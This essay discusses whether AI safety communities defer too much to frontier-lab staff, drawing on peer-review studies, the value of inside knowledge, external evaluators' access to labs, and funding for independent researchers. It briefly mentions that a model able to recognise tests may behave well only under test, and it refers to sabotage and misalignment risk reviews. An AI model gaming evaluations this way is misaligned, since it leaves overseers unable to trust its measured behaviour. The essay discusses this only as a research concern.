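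In *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022), researchers report that hiding names reduced prestige bias less than they had hoped, and that reviewers disagreed more when they couldn't see who had written a paper. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a newer field experiment by Tim Pleskac and colleagues with 530 conference submissions, found that visible names favoured papers with more senior coauthors. The top-rated submissions under the two systems overlapped by only 40%, though part of the difference was noise. The greater agreement when names are visible doesn't prove that reviewers are more accurate, because reviewers who share a belief about who is good will tend to agree for that reason alone. Similarly, if three trusted advisers suggest the same person to a conference organiser, their agreement doesn't prove that the person is good.

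### Names as a way of getting attention

A name can also determine whether anyone reads the work. Simcoe and Waguespack studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose engineers set technical standards for the internet. It announced each new proposal by email, and between 2000 and 2003 its clerical staff often replaced some authors' names with "et al." when they were overloaded. Sometimes the missing name belonged to the chair of a working group, a role similar to a journal editor's. The full list of authors still appeared on the proposal's front page.

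Proposals by individuals had about a 7% chance of publication. A chair among the authors raised that chance by about 10 percentage points if the email showed the chair's name. Hiding the name removed 6.6 of those points, after allowing for the general effect of "et al.", so about two-thirds of the chairs' advantage came from the visible name. This estimate depends heavily on 127 proposals in which the chair's name was missing. When Simcoe and Waguespack also accounted for the authors' earlier publications, the effect was tied to those publications and no longer to being a chair, which suggests that engineers responded to a person's record as much as to their rank.

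They think a chair's name helps because it draws attention. About 80 new or revised documents arrived each week, averaging 23 pages, and proposals were discussed on fewer mailing lists when the chair's name was missing. Hiding a chair's name made no difference for the 1,326 drafts that working groups had more or less commissioned, nearly half of which were published, because people were going to read those anyway.

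Simcoe and Waguespack then tried to find out whether the engineers were making a sound guess about quality or favouring high-ranking colleagues. They borrowed a test from the economist Gary Becker. If reviewers hold a favoured group to a lower standard, the work they accept from that group should be worse on average. Chairs' published documents were cited no less than others in patents, and more in the Task Force's own documents, where citing a chair may be partly politeness. The figures for academic journals were inconclusive. They concluded, tentatively, that the names were a useful guide to quality. They acknowledge that if chairs also write a few exceptional documents, these can raise the average and conceal a lenient standard for the rest.

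Azoulay and colleagues studied what happens when a scientist's status rises but the work stays the same. They took 3,636 articles that biologists had published before winning appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American funder, and matched them with articles by scientists who had won lesser prizes early in their careers. The articles in each pair had appeared in the same journal in the same year and had nearly the same citation history until the appointment.

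Overall the appointment made little difference, but it did help articles published in the year before it. They received 24 more citations over ten years than their counterparts, which averaged 68. Older articles, about which other scientists had presumably made up their minds, gained little or nothing. The effect was about twice as large in less prestigious journals as in better ones, and larger for articles on novel subjects and for winners who were younger or less eminent. Azoulay and colleagues also used the more common method of comparing scientists with similar records, and found a bigger effect. More than a third of that effect disappeared when they required the articles to come from the same journal. Anyone who compares lab researchers with independents of similar seniority, without looking at the work itself, is likely to exaggerate the status gap in the same way.

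### How far the results apply to AI safety

These researchers studied journals, conferences and a standards body, not rationalists or effective altruists, and only Tomkins and colleagues measured the effect of a company's name. The odds of 2.10 from WSDM and the two-thirds figure from the Task Force therefore can't be assumed to hold at EA Global.

Names matter more when people are less sure of a work's quality, and this is the pattern that carries over best to AI safety. Simcoe and Waguespack found it among internet engineers, and Azoulay and colleagues found it among biologists by several measures. AI safety is a young field in which a good deal of the work is hard to judge, and much of it appears on forums without formal review. If its members behave like other researchers, an employer's name should help newcomers most, as Chughtai's remark about legibility suggested. *Does single blind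 peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that people new to a conference had a smaller share of the papers where reviewers could see authors' names. The comparison was not an experiment, so conferences that hide names may differ in other ways.

The effect could be weaker in these two communities because they are small, and many of the people who hand out invitations already know the candidates. Huber and colleagues, by contrast, thought that few of their reviewers had ever met Smith. A grantmaker who has worked with someone for a year has a high w and little use for the employer's name. A lab's name can also count against a person in these communities, whereas few reviewers at WSDM probably thought worse of a paper because its author worked at Google. If some readers admire a lab and others disapprove of it, their reactions could cancel out in an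 average and make it seem that nobody cares where a person works.

Rationalists' commitment to judging arguments on their merits does not necessarily make them less susceptible to names than other people. Scientists share that commitment, and the finance professors who reviewed Smith's paper presumably believed that they were judging the paper rather than its author.

An experiment in these communities would not be hard to design. MATS could hide employers' names from half of the advisers who score its would-be mentors, although advisers who know the field would recognise many of them anyway. Essays by unknown writers would work better. Half the readers would be told, truthfully, that the author works at a frontier lab, and the other half would see no employer. If the two groups differed only on whether the author was worth inviting to speak, the readers who saw the employer's name might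 be making a sensible guess from it. If the groups also differed on whether the essay was clearly organised, which readers could judge for themselves, that would look much more like a halo effect.

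## Access to models and inside knowledge

The second argument for paying more attention to lab staff is that they know things outsiders don't. They use some models months before the public does, read results that their employers never publish, and hear about company plans. If two researchers are equally able, the one who has seen more deserves more trust on some questions. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, 80,000 Hours similarly lists stronger models, more compute and better information among the reasons a safety researcher might do much better work inside a lab.

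### Compute, model internals and company decisions

Access can mean compute, model internals or information about decisions, and each helps with different questions. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models. Researchers need it for questions that only large experiments can answer, such as whether a method for making a model honest still works when the model is ten times bigger. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that it also lets them run more small experiments. A job at a big technology company doesn't guarantee compute, however. The commenter had worked at Microsoft, where some teams had the equivalent of about two V100s (an old Nvidia chip), less than a student can rent.

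Model internals are the numbers a network learns in training, called its weights, and the activity inside it as it runs. Researchers study them to find out whether a model's answers conceal information it has. The raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning that some models write before answering, can also help, but companies often withhold it. Outsiders can do this kind of research on models whose developers publish the weights, but these don't include the strongest models. Results from an open model may not hold for a stronger one that a lab trained differently.

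Information about a company's decisions includes what it is training, which safety measures it actually applies, and how its managers react when a test goes badly. This information helps people judge whether to trust the company's assurances. Researchers can't get it by having more compute, and a policy employee may have plenty of it without ever running an experiment.

David Krueger, a Montreal professor, told Transformer that many researchers think they have to work in industry to study the best models. Some, he said, feel their work is "less relevant if you don't have model access". But access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do, so it is often wrong to assume that an OpenAI or Anthropic employee has inside knowledge. The feeling Krueger described is also a poor guide to which work matters, as the labs' adoption of Redwood's AI control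 research shows.

### How much inside information is worth

In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who works at Redwood, tried to quantify the value of inside information in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He imagined choosing between a job at a frontier lab and a crystal ball that would tell him everything he was going to know n months later, and asked how large n would have to be for the two to be equally useful in making AI go well. He guessed 2.5 months, and the median answer from the lab employees he had asked was similar.

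Shlegeris thought the most important thing insiders know is how companies train their current models to be safe and what goes wrong when they do. For instance, little is public about how labs do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He ranked early knowledge of what new models can do second. OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. But Shlegeris thought competition had since made such long delays impractical. He ranked technical tricks last, because most of what researchers know about the risk of misalignment doesn't depend on them.

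Lab employees don't learn everything either, because companies keep some projects from their own staff and the most interesting secret may belong to a competitor. Shlegeris estimated that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between someone like him and the company's chief executive. Some lab employees he knew had moderately changed their views on misalignment because of what they learned inside, while others told him that inside information had made no great difference.

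The estimate of 2.5 months applies to Shlegeris, an unusually well-connected outsider who talks to lab researchers all the time and hears rumours from several companies. A researcher without such friends would be further behind, but could catch up a good deal by making them, without joining a lab. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews, similarly found that people in the field share many ideas over lunch at labs and in shared offices but never write them down. Part of the apparent advantage of working at a lab therefore comes from knowing people in Berkeley or London.

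Readers of Shlegeris's post raised two good objections to such a low figure. One reader argued that people learn more from running their own experiments than from reading other people's results, so a crystal ball is a poor substitute for a lab job. Another wrote that people inside labs work on ideas years before anyone knows whether the ideas will succeed, and found this far more informative than what researchers post on Twitter. Shlegeris also has a reason to favour a low number, since Redwood's work depends on outsiders knowing enough to be useful. He called his conclusion uncertain and wanted someone to do a proper survey.

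He expected the gap to shrink at first, then perhaps grow much larger if one company used AI to speed up its own research, pulled ahead, and no longer needed to release its best models. There are some early signs of this. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's most capable model in July 2026 was an internal one called "Model 2", although it was only slightly better overall than the company's Mythos 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

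### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

METR could make that judgement because Anthropic had shown it a private version of the risk report and much other unpublished data. A few outsiders now see more of a lab than many of its own employees do, and their access has grown quickly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

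The terms of that exercise were generous to the companies. Any of them could have dropped out without the public finding out. They could also remove non-public information, and METR mentioned a removal only when it thought it was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

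On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. The older terms had allowed a veto. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they had worked from a single internal document and that Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it removed nothing.

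The new access let METR see evidence that it couldn't publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Readers learn METR's overall conclusions but can't check most of what led to them, so they have to defer to METR, much as they would to a lab employee who couldn't discuss the details. Unlike most lab employees, though, METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

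In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) doubted that METR is independent enough for this role, objecting that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also quoted METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab staff. These ties make METR a weaker check on the company. They also suggest that outsiders get deep access partly because the companies already know and trust them, which doesn't help a newcomer living on grants.

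Ajeya Cotra objects to any reliance on private judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. METR's assessment gives some support to this view, because both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Even someone with full access can be unable to answer questions like these.

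### Leo Gao's argument from inside OpenAI

In 2026 Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on LessWrong that safety researchers at the labs form their beliefs in "extremely distorted" conditions. Gao wanted people to consider this when deciding where to work. Gao complained, among other things, that lab staff overestimate the value of their inside knowledge and are too quick to dismiss outside work as irrelevant.

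The other distortions on Gao's list come mostly from working for a company with products to sell. Researchers have an incentive to work on things that make models more capable or can go into a product. When a method already works, they have little reason to think hard about how it might fail on much stronger systems. They come to believe that it is good for their company to move faster and win, which Gao thought was especially common at Anthropic. They trust what they can observe far more than abstract arguments. They find it easy to justify their work as a tiny improvement to something huge, so they attempt fewer ambitious projects.

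As evidence, Gao said that typical lab employees often underestimate how fast AI will improve and how alarming its alignment failures will be. If so, this weakens the argument from inside knowledge, since people who see the models first should be better at predicting them. But a commenter replied that many people outside the labs had also underestimated AI progress. Showing that the labs distort judgement would require forecasts from both groups on the same questions, and nobody in the discussion had any.

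Another reader suggested a way that accurate inside information could mislead people. If a lab's private models behave much worse than its public ones, employees may call a public model very well aligned because they are comparing it with the private ones. This is speculation, but it doesn't require anyone at the lab to be dishonest or badly informed.

The same reader agreed with Gao overall but worried that the post would please LessWrong readers too easily. The reader wrote that people at labs could accuse LessWrong of distortions almost as plausibly, and that the argument would become "a battle of dueling priors". In what appears to be Gao's reply, Gao accepted that LessWrong has its own distortions, in roughly the opposite direction, and recommended spending time in both places. Gao had already said that LessWrong would benefit from trusting observation slightly more over abstract argument,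 and also complained that people there imitate ideas without understanding them, but still considered LessWrong "much closer to sane". The advice to try both did not convince the reader, because people can always make themselves look moderate by choosing which extremes to stand between.

Gao belonged to the group Gao criticised, so the criticism is more credible than the same complaint from a rival nonprofit. It is still one employee's impression. OpenAI may differ from other labs, and a safety team may differ from the rest of its company.

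### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In the discussion of Gao's post, someone quoted a warning Daniel Ellsberg gave Henry Kissinger in late 1968. Ellsberg had analysed the Vietnam War for the Pentagon and the RAND Corporation, and Kissinger was about to enter government and receive clearances higher than top secret. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir.

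Ellsberg predicted that the secrets would at first exhilarate Kissinger. Almost at once, Kissinger would feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without knowing what officials knew, and that feeling would last about two weeks. Then he would get used to having the information and start to think that everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to discover that it was often wrong and left a great deal out. Meanwhile, whenever someone without clearances gave him advice, he would wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said that the question is so hard to answer that people give up and stop listening, even to those with far more experience than they have. He had seen this happen to colleagues and to himself.

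Ellsberg treated the secrets as real information that at first made Kissinger's predecessors better informed than their critics. The harm came when those officials used the secrets as a reason to ignore people whose advice didn't depend on them. By Ellsberg's account, he urged Kissinger in 1970 to read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of decisions about Vietnam, but Kissinger doubted there was anything to learn from them because "we make policy very differently now".

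Someone who appears to be Gao replied that the quoted passages were "so bang on accurate to my experience" and added that the vast majority of lab employees have been at a lab for less than two or three years. On Ellsberg's timetable, most of them would not yet have learned the limits of what they know. One of Shlegeris's readers similarly described employees who disregard outside research on a capability when they are sure their company has the secret to it.

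The comparison has limits. The Nation's *Who Will Tell the People?* is an admiring review of the memoir, but the reviewer questioned how well Ellsberg understood his relations with other people, and his account of the conversation with Kissinger depends on that understanding. Lab secrets also differ from state secrets because many become public within months and safety researchers at labs regularly talk to outsiders. An employee who dismissed a critic in March because of an unreleased model may have to explain the dismissal in June, when the critic can use the model too.

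The warning suggests a way to judge an insider's claim to know better. Sometimes an outsider's advice rests on a factual mistake, perhaps about how a company trains its models. An insider is right to reject such advice, and should usually be able to say which assumption is wrong even if they can't reveal the correct answer. But trade secrets don't refute the argument that a model which can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. An insider who dismisses that argument with "you'd think differently if you'd seen what I've seen" is doing what Ellsberg described.

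### From research results to policy advice

Lab staff also receive deference on questions where their research and inside knowledge are of little help. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes this problem in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*. After he gives talks about his research, people ask whether it will help with alignment, or whether any of it matters unless all the labs take alignment seriously. He is happy to try to answer, but thinks people take his answers far too seriously.

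Nanda's main reason is that researchers get less feedback on strategy than on research. An interpretability researcher with a bad idea often finds out quickly, because the experiment fails. Someone with a bad idea about how governments and companies will handle powerful AI may never find out, or may find out too late. Nanda argues that some researchers do well because they get constant correction, and that without it they form bad opinions and keep them. Strategy also requires knowledge of other fields, which nobody tested for when hiring them as researchers. He considers a good research record weak evidence of good strategic judgement. Several ground-breaking results would be stronger evidence, though mainly of an ability to pursue ambitious research.

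Respect for a technical result could turn into deference on policy like this:

1. A lab researcher publishes a good paper on interpretability. Specialists can check much of it, and they respect the researcher for sound reasons.
2. A conference invites the researcher to speak. People who couldn't check the paper take the invitation as a sign that the speaker is important.
3. Someone in the audience asks whether governments should slow AI down, and the researcher gives an honest opinion.
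4. Listeners trust the opinion about as much as they trusted the talk. They may trust it even more because of the speaker's employer, since the speaker might know something that can't be said in public.
5. Some of them repeat it to grantmakers or officials as what people at the labs think. An official who hears it from three of them may count three opinions where there is only one.

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much a researcher's papers should count when judging their views on a policy. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between the quality of a person's papers and their research skill, 0.4 between research skill and strategic judgement, and 0.5 between strategic judgement and being right about this particular policy. If each depends only on the one before it, the correlation between papers and policy is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16. We should then expect a researcher whose papers are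 two standard deviations above average, better than about 98% of the field's, to be only 0.32 standard deviations above average on the policy, at about the 63rd percentile. Relevant inside knowledge would raise that figure. A lab employee may well know whether the company could comply with a proposed rule by next year, but is less likely to have special knowledge of whether the rule would be good for the world.

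One of Nanda's readers thought he had misunderstood his audience. The reader argued that people at conferences recognise a member of an elite and want to hear what insiders are saying, much as people ask film stars about geopolitics, and that they don't confuse skill at research with skill at strategy. The reader admitted attending one of Nanda's sessions at EA Global largely because Nanda had come top of his class in mathematics at Cambridge. If this is right, warning people that the two skills differ won't reduce the deference much. Another reader thought the warning might even increase it, because people would take Nanda's modesty as another reason to trust him. Nanda agreed that this was bad for everyone's thinking but admitted that it was useful to him.

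The deference affects the field's opinions as well as individual careers. A LessWrong commenter argued that the labs' incentives strongly influence the general feeling about how hard alignment is, since more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier labs. If the labs employ a quarter of the field, they have half its talent only if their average researcher counts for as much as three people elsewhere in the field. If they employ a tenth, each must count for nine. The commenter was criticising the labs' influence, but made an estimate that assumes their staff are much better than everyone else.

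Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people also defer to those whom funders rate highly. In a LessWrong comment he recalled meeting Leopold Aschenbrenner, later a hedge fund manager, who asked why he hadn't moved his forecasts towards those of all the smart people who expected powerful AI to take longer. Yudkowsky associated that view with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and a date of about 2050. He says he replied that he didn't consider those people his equals in judgement, and that Aschenbrenner looked at him with contempt and walked away. People from Open Philanthropy later told him that they had avoided groupthink because they allowed dissent. Yudkowsky thinks they allowed it only within limits, and froze out anyone who refused to defer to people they considered high enough in status.

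This is Yudkowsky's memory of a private conversation, combined with his theory about an organisation he disagreed with, and the Open Philanthropy people he mentions saw it differently. Another commenter described being dismissed in a similar way around 2021 after suggesting that powerful AI might come soon. AI has since advanced faster than a date of 2050 suggested, which supports Yudkowsky's forecast but not his account of how a funder treated dissenters. If that account is accurate, the pressure to defer came from a grantmaker and its circle, and would have affected independent researchers who needed grants whether or not anyone at a lab was involved.

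## Why technical independent researchers are overlooked

The people who hand out grants, invitations and jobs can reward good research only if they recognise it. Legibility is how easily an outsider can tell whether a piece of work is good, and it varies a lot between kinds of research. Suppose someone reports that a well-known model behaves better when a prompt looks like a safety test. If the developer has published the model's weights, thousands of people can run the same prompts and check the result. A reader who doesn't rerun them can still form a reasonable opinion in an afternoon by looking at the number of prompts and the controls.

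A theoretical agenda may take weeks to assess. Someone might spend years on a mathematical account of what a concept is, hoping it will eventually help people find particular concepts inside an AI system. To judge this work, a reader has to learn the definitions, check the proofs, and decide whether the assumptions hold for real neural networks and whether success would make AI safer. Most people give up partway and either rely on the researcher's reputation or form no opinion.

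Hard-to-judge work is probably more common outside the labs than inside them. Experiments cost money and companies own the strongest models, whereas theory, which is harder to judge, mainly takes time. Many independent researchers still choose work that is easy to judge.

### Wentworth's work on natural abstractions

John Wentworth has one of the best-known agendas of this kind. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of minds, including artificial ones, will come to use roughly the same concepts, because only certain summaries of a physical system help to predict anything far away. For example, the exact positions of the molecules in a balloon don't matter to someone across the room, but the temperature and pressure might. If the hypothesis is right, an AI system probably has internal concepts that match human ones, which researchers could look for and use to specify the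 system's goals. If it is wrong, a very capable system might think in terms that nobody can translate.

In later work with David Lorell, Wentworth made part of this precise. If the same biased coin is flipped in two long batches, someone who already knows its bias learns nothing more about the second batch from seeing the first. Either batch alone is also enough to estimate the bias very closely. Wentworth and Lorell call a hidden quantity with both properties a natural latent.

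Another mind might predict the flips equally well but explain them with a different hidden quantity, Λ′, given which the two batches are also independent. Λ′ must then contain all the information in Λ. If two observers each see one batch, both can work out Λ, so they always agree about it. But their batches are independent given Λ′, so their conclusions about Λ are too, and independent conclusions can agree every time only if Λ′ already fixes the value of Λ. The second mind therefore has the first mind's concept, possibly along with other information.

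A reader can follow that argument in a few minutes but needs far longer to judge whether trained networks contain natural latents, whether those latents include anything people care about, and whether the result is still true when the conditions hold only approximately.

Wentworth published most of this in posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and people did engage with it. *December 2021*, a report from the Long-Term Future Fund (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), lists $50,000 for his alignment research among the grants recommended to a private funder. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who all worked outside the frontier labs, posted a long review. They wrote out formal proofs of several results, but objected that some central claims lacked theoretical support, that there were few experiments, and that Wentworth made little use of the academic literature.

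Wentworth got this very fair reading without a lab affiliation, but it took three trained researchers, and Wentworth already had many readers on the forum. An unknown researcher with an equally difficult agenda is unlikely to find three people willing to do the same.

### Publishing and learning alone

Peer review would guarantee an unknown author a few readers, because reviewers have to read the papers they agree to review, while nobody on a forum has to read anything. But safety researchers often skip journals and conferences, mostly because they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They tended to say that they already worked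 with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. The first reason makes sense for someone at Anthropic or Redwood, but it is a poor one for someone working alone, who has the most to gain from guaranteed readers.

Without reviewers, authors depend on publicity. Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, said researchers have less reason to publish at a conference if their standing mostly depends on "how many Twitter likes you get". A lab has communications staff and a large following, and a paper with 20 authors has 20 people to mention it to their friends. Independents have to publicize their own work, but they have the advantage that nobody can stop them from publishing. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who went through papers and blog posts, mostly worrying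 about how the work would look, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

Mentors are also scarce for people who want to do open-ended theory. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, an applicant to MATS with no PhD or coding skills said it was "incredibly difficult" to find a mentor who would let them think and write about intelligence until they had a thesis. Most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis. Pranjal Garg describes a similar experience in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026). Garg's applications were mostly unsuccessful, and applying mainly meant reading mentors' pages "project after project".

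A MATS mentor in the same comments blamed incentives, saying that fellows' careers benefit most from "legible projects" even when mentors want them to think carefully. The mentor had spent a 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety, produced a few blog posts, and considered the time useful. For a recent cohort, this mentor chose people who seemed happy to do the same. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, agrees that its mentors have shifted from theory to experiments and thinks this is good. He also suspects that the shift may partly reverse, because AI agents will take over more of the experimental work and make theoretical ideas easier to test.

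### Grants to individuals

For years the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, was the obvious source of money for a lone researcher. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for a year of independent alignment research. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund accepted 37.4% of applications and paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, or about $37,000 each. These figures cover organisations as well as individuals.

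If the next funder takes three months to decide, a theorist on a one-year grant has to apply again after nine months and needs something to show by then. Someone with a slow, difficult idea therefore has good reason to put it aside and run a small experiment instead.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. Caleb Parikh, who led it, gave several reasons for the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other funders had moved into the field, and he and his colleagues had other work that they thought might do more good. Many of the grants he was most excited about, including some to individuals, were also legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses the fund. These grants took a disproportionate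 amount of time, and he noticed that he was limiting himself to grants the Centre could easily handle. So some independents may have lost funding for reasons unrelated to their research.

Individuals can still apply to its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which is always open and doesn't require an introduction. The fund says its grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000. But it began with only about $1 million, enough for some 23 grants of the old fund's average size, and is trying to raise more. In its launch announcement, the fund also argues that the field lacks organisations, which favours applicants who want to start one over those who want to spend five years proving theorems alone.

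Most of the old fund's remaining money, about $2.8 million, was to go to existing applicants and other projects, largely through a new platform where funders choose whose recommendations to follow. Oliver Habryka, who launched the platform, expected its first round to distribute $15–25 million and further rounds to follow every three months. Individuals are eligible. The evaluators listed in his announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who both know theoretical alignment work well.

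Another evaluator described their choices in November, also under the title *Lightcone Commons* (2026). About $5 million was given out on their recommendations, with only about 4% going to AI safety work and 53% to policy. This was partly because they worried that safety work sometimes subsidises AI companies' research, and partly because, they wrote, "I don't know what good AI safety work looks like". They said that a good application should explain, among other things, "Who knows of your project and respects it". Their choices were unusual, and they were admirably frank about them, disclosing that 30–40% of the money went to people they were close to or had some other conflict of interest with. Asking who respects a project is sensible if you can't judge it yourself, but it means that unknown researchers need a reputation before they can get funding for the work that would earn them one.

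The platform Lightcone Commons tells funders on its website that there are "very few reliable proxies" for the quality of a grant. The blogger Scott Alexander ran into the same problem with a grants programme that covers many subjects besides AI. He funded 42 of 654 applications, and *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) gives as one reason for rejections that reviewers couldn't evaluate some proposals deeply enough. An applicant rejected for that reason doesn't learn whether the idea was good.

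Other recent money is harder for a lone theorist to use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and its partners have £27 million for alignment research. They received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000, but in credits for experiments on open models, which can't cover living costs. Manifund lists smaller grants from 2025 and 2026, such as $20,000 for a project called Luthien and $5,000 for an alignment seminar.

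### Complaints about prestige

*The Cost of a Closed Loop* describes a newcomer's early success and the rejections that followed. Its pseudonymous author designs AI products and wanted to use AI to protect animals. A hackathon led to a fellowship, and the fellowship led to a product that she was soon giving talks about. By her account, one AI safety organisation then rejected her three times in nine months. An introductory course rejected her from its technical version, suggested the non-technical one, and rejected her from that two days later. Meanwhile, a friend showed her fundraising material from the organisation that had rejected her three times, and it described her product. One of the organisation's leaders then asked whether she would volunteer as a graphic designer.

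She blames a closed circle of people, mostly men, who recommend one another. Her best evidence is that the organisation used her product, because somebody there must have thought it worth showing to funders. That doesn't prove she would have suited the programmes she applied to, and the organisations, which she doesn't name, have not given their side. Another programme reversed its rejection as soon as she asked for feedback, which suggests some of these decisions were close or careless. But she is not a technical researcher, and none of the organisations that rejected her was a frontier lab. Her experience is evidence that knowing people helps, which is a different advantage from having worked at OpenAI.

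Most applicants should now also expect repeated rejection. Kidd reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Suppose an unusually strong candidate has four times the average chance, about 17%, at each of six equally selective programmes. If the decisions are independent, all six will reject that candidate about a third of the time. Applications to MATS are growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of people who end up working in the field grows by a factor of 1.25. If that continued for three years, the number of applicants per job would triple, and many more good people would have experiences like hers.

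Kabir Kumar said the title of *Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field* referred to programmes choosing people who looked good over people who were likely to help solve alignment. *A rocket interpretability analogy* includes a similar complaint that many training programmes prepare people for jobs with large salaries and prestige as "a flawed proxy" for reducing the risk. Kumar later decided that programmes were choosing people for prestige less than he had thought. He came to see the problem as organisations not doing enough to publicise their successful recruits with unusual backgrounds, or to make clear which programmes don't require prestige. If he is right, some such people are giving up on programmes that would have taken them.

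Kidd complains that the field undervalues founders. He thinks rationalists admire "wizard power", such as original research, more than "king power", the ability to organise large numbers of people. This preference favours independent researchers over founders, unlike the divide between lab and independent researchers. He writes that training programmes have lower status than the research organisations they helped to build. He also accuses grantmakers of sometimes deliberately holding back the growth of new organisations, and cites an influential 2022 memo that warned against diluting the field's quality.

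This may also be partly because it is hard to tell how much a training programme contributed to its graduates' research, since the papers have the graduates' names on them. But Kidd calls his post "a lot of hot takes", and his commenters disputed much of it. Neel Nanda replied that founding an organisation is already "pretty high status", at least once it seems to have some momentum. Another commenter thought the best organisations came from people who had also written a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem, which would give the field a reason to look for research ability in founders.

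### Neglect or fair rejection

Some independent work gets little attention because people looked at it and thought it was weak or irrelevant. Leopold Aschenbrenner expressed this view early, in 2023, shortly before joining OpenAI. He was "really, really skeptical" that abstract work such as decision theory, which he associated with MIRI and similar independent researchers, would solve alignment. He expected alignment to be a machine-learning problem, and he said nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and "dumb hacks". He thought someone who never worked with a real model was unlikely to find the answer.

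Aschenbrenner objected to researchers' methods whether or not they worked at a lab, so he was not simply favouring the labs. He described Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, as the most respected alignment researcher in most circles, but dismissed his research at the time as "galaxy-brained math proofs". He also doubted that interpretability, including the work of Anthropic's Chris Olah, would be ready in time. He considered the labs' plan the most plausible he knew of, and found it embarrassing that nobody had a better one.

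Experimental work has since become dominant, but its success in attracting people and money doesn't prove he was right. Richard Ngo charges in *What just happened?* that such "pragmatic alignment" advanced capabilities. Even if that is true, any particular piece of theory may still have been bad.

A dispute over MATS's choice of mentors shows how hard it can be to tell neglect from fair rejection. A commenter called Jeremy accused MATS of having "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd answered that Jeremy meant two mentors, whose research he considered important. He said the decision had been tough, and that he had based it on feedback from past fellows and advice from a committee that included experts in the mentors' field. He added that one of the two had seemed to want an engineering assistant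 more than a research fellow. Jeremy conceded that he didn't know the details, apologised for singling out MATS, and praised how well it was run. But he didn't accept the committee as an excuse, because he thought most of the alignment field was wrong about which problems matter.

Experts had considered these two mentors' work, so the mentors hadn't been overlooked. But if Jeremy is right, the experts share a mistake, and consulting more of them won't correct it. A researcher in that position has had a fair hearing from people with the wrong standards, so it would be misleading to call this neglect, and more publicity might not help.

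Readers can also be right to ignore most of what they ignore and still miss most of the good work. Suppose there are 100 experimental posts and 100 theoretical posts, with 10 good ones in each set, and that readers decide from a quick look whether to go on. The quick look wrongly passes 9 of the 90 poor posts in either set. It picks out 8 of the 10 good experiments but, because theory is harder to judge, only 3 of the 10 good theoretical posts. (These numbers are invented.)

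| Type of post | Good, noticed | Good, ignored | Poor, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 8 | 2 | 81 |
| Theory | 3 | 7 | 81 |

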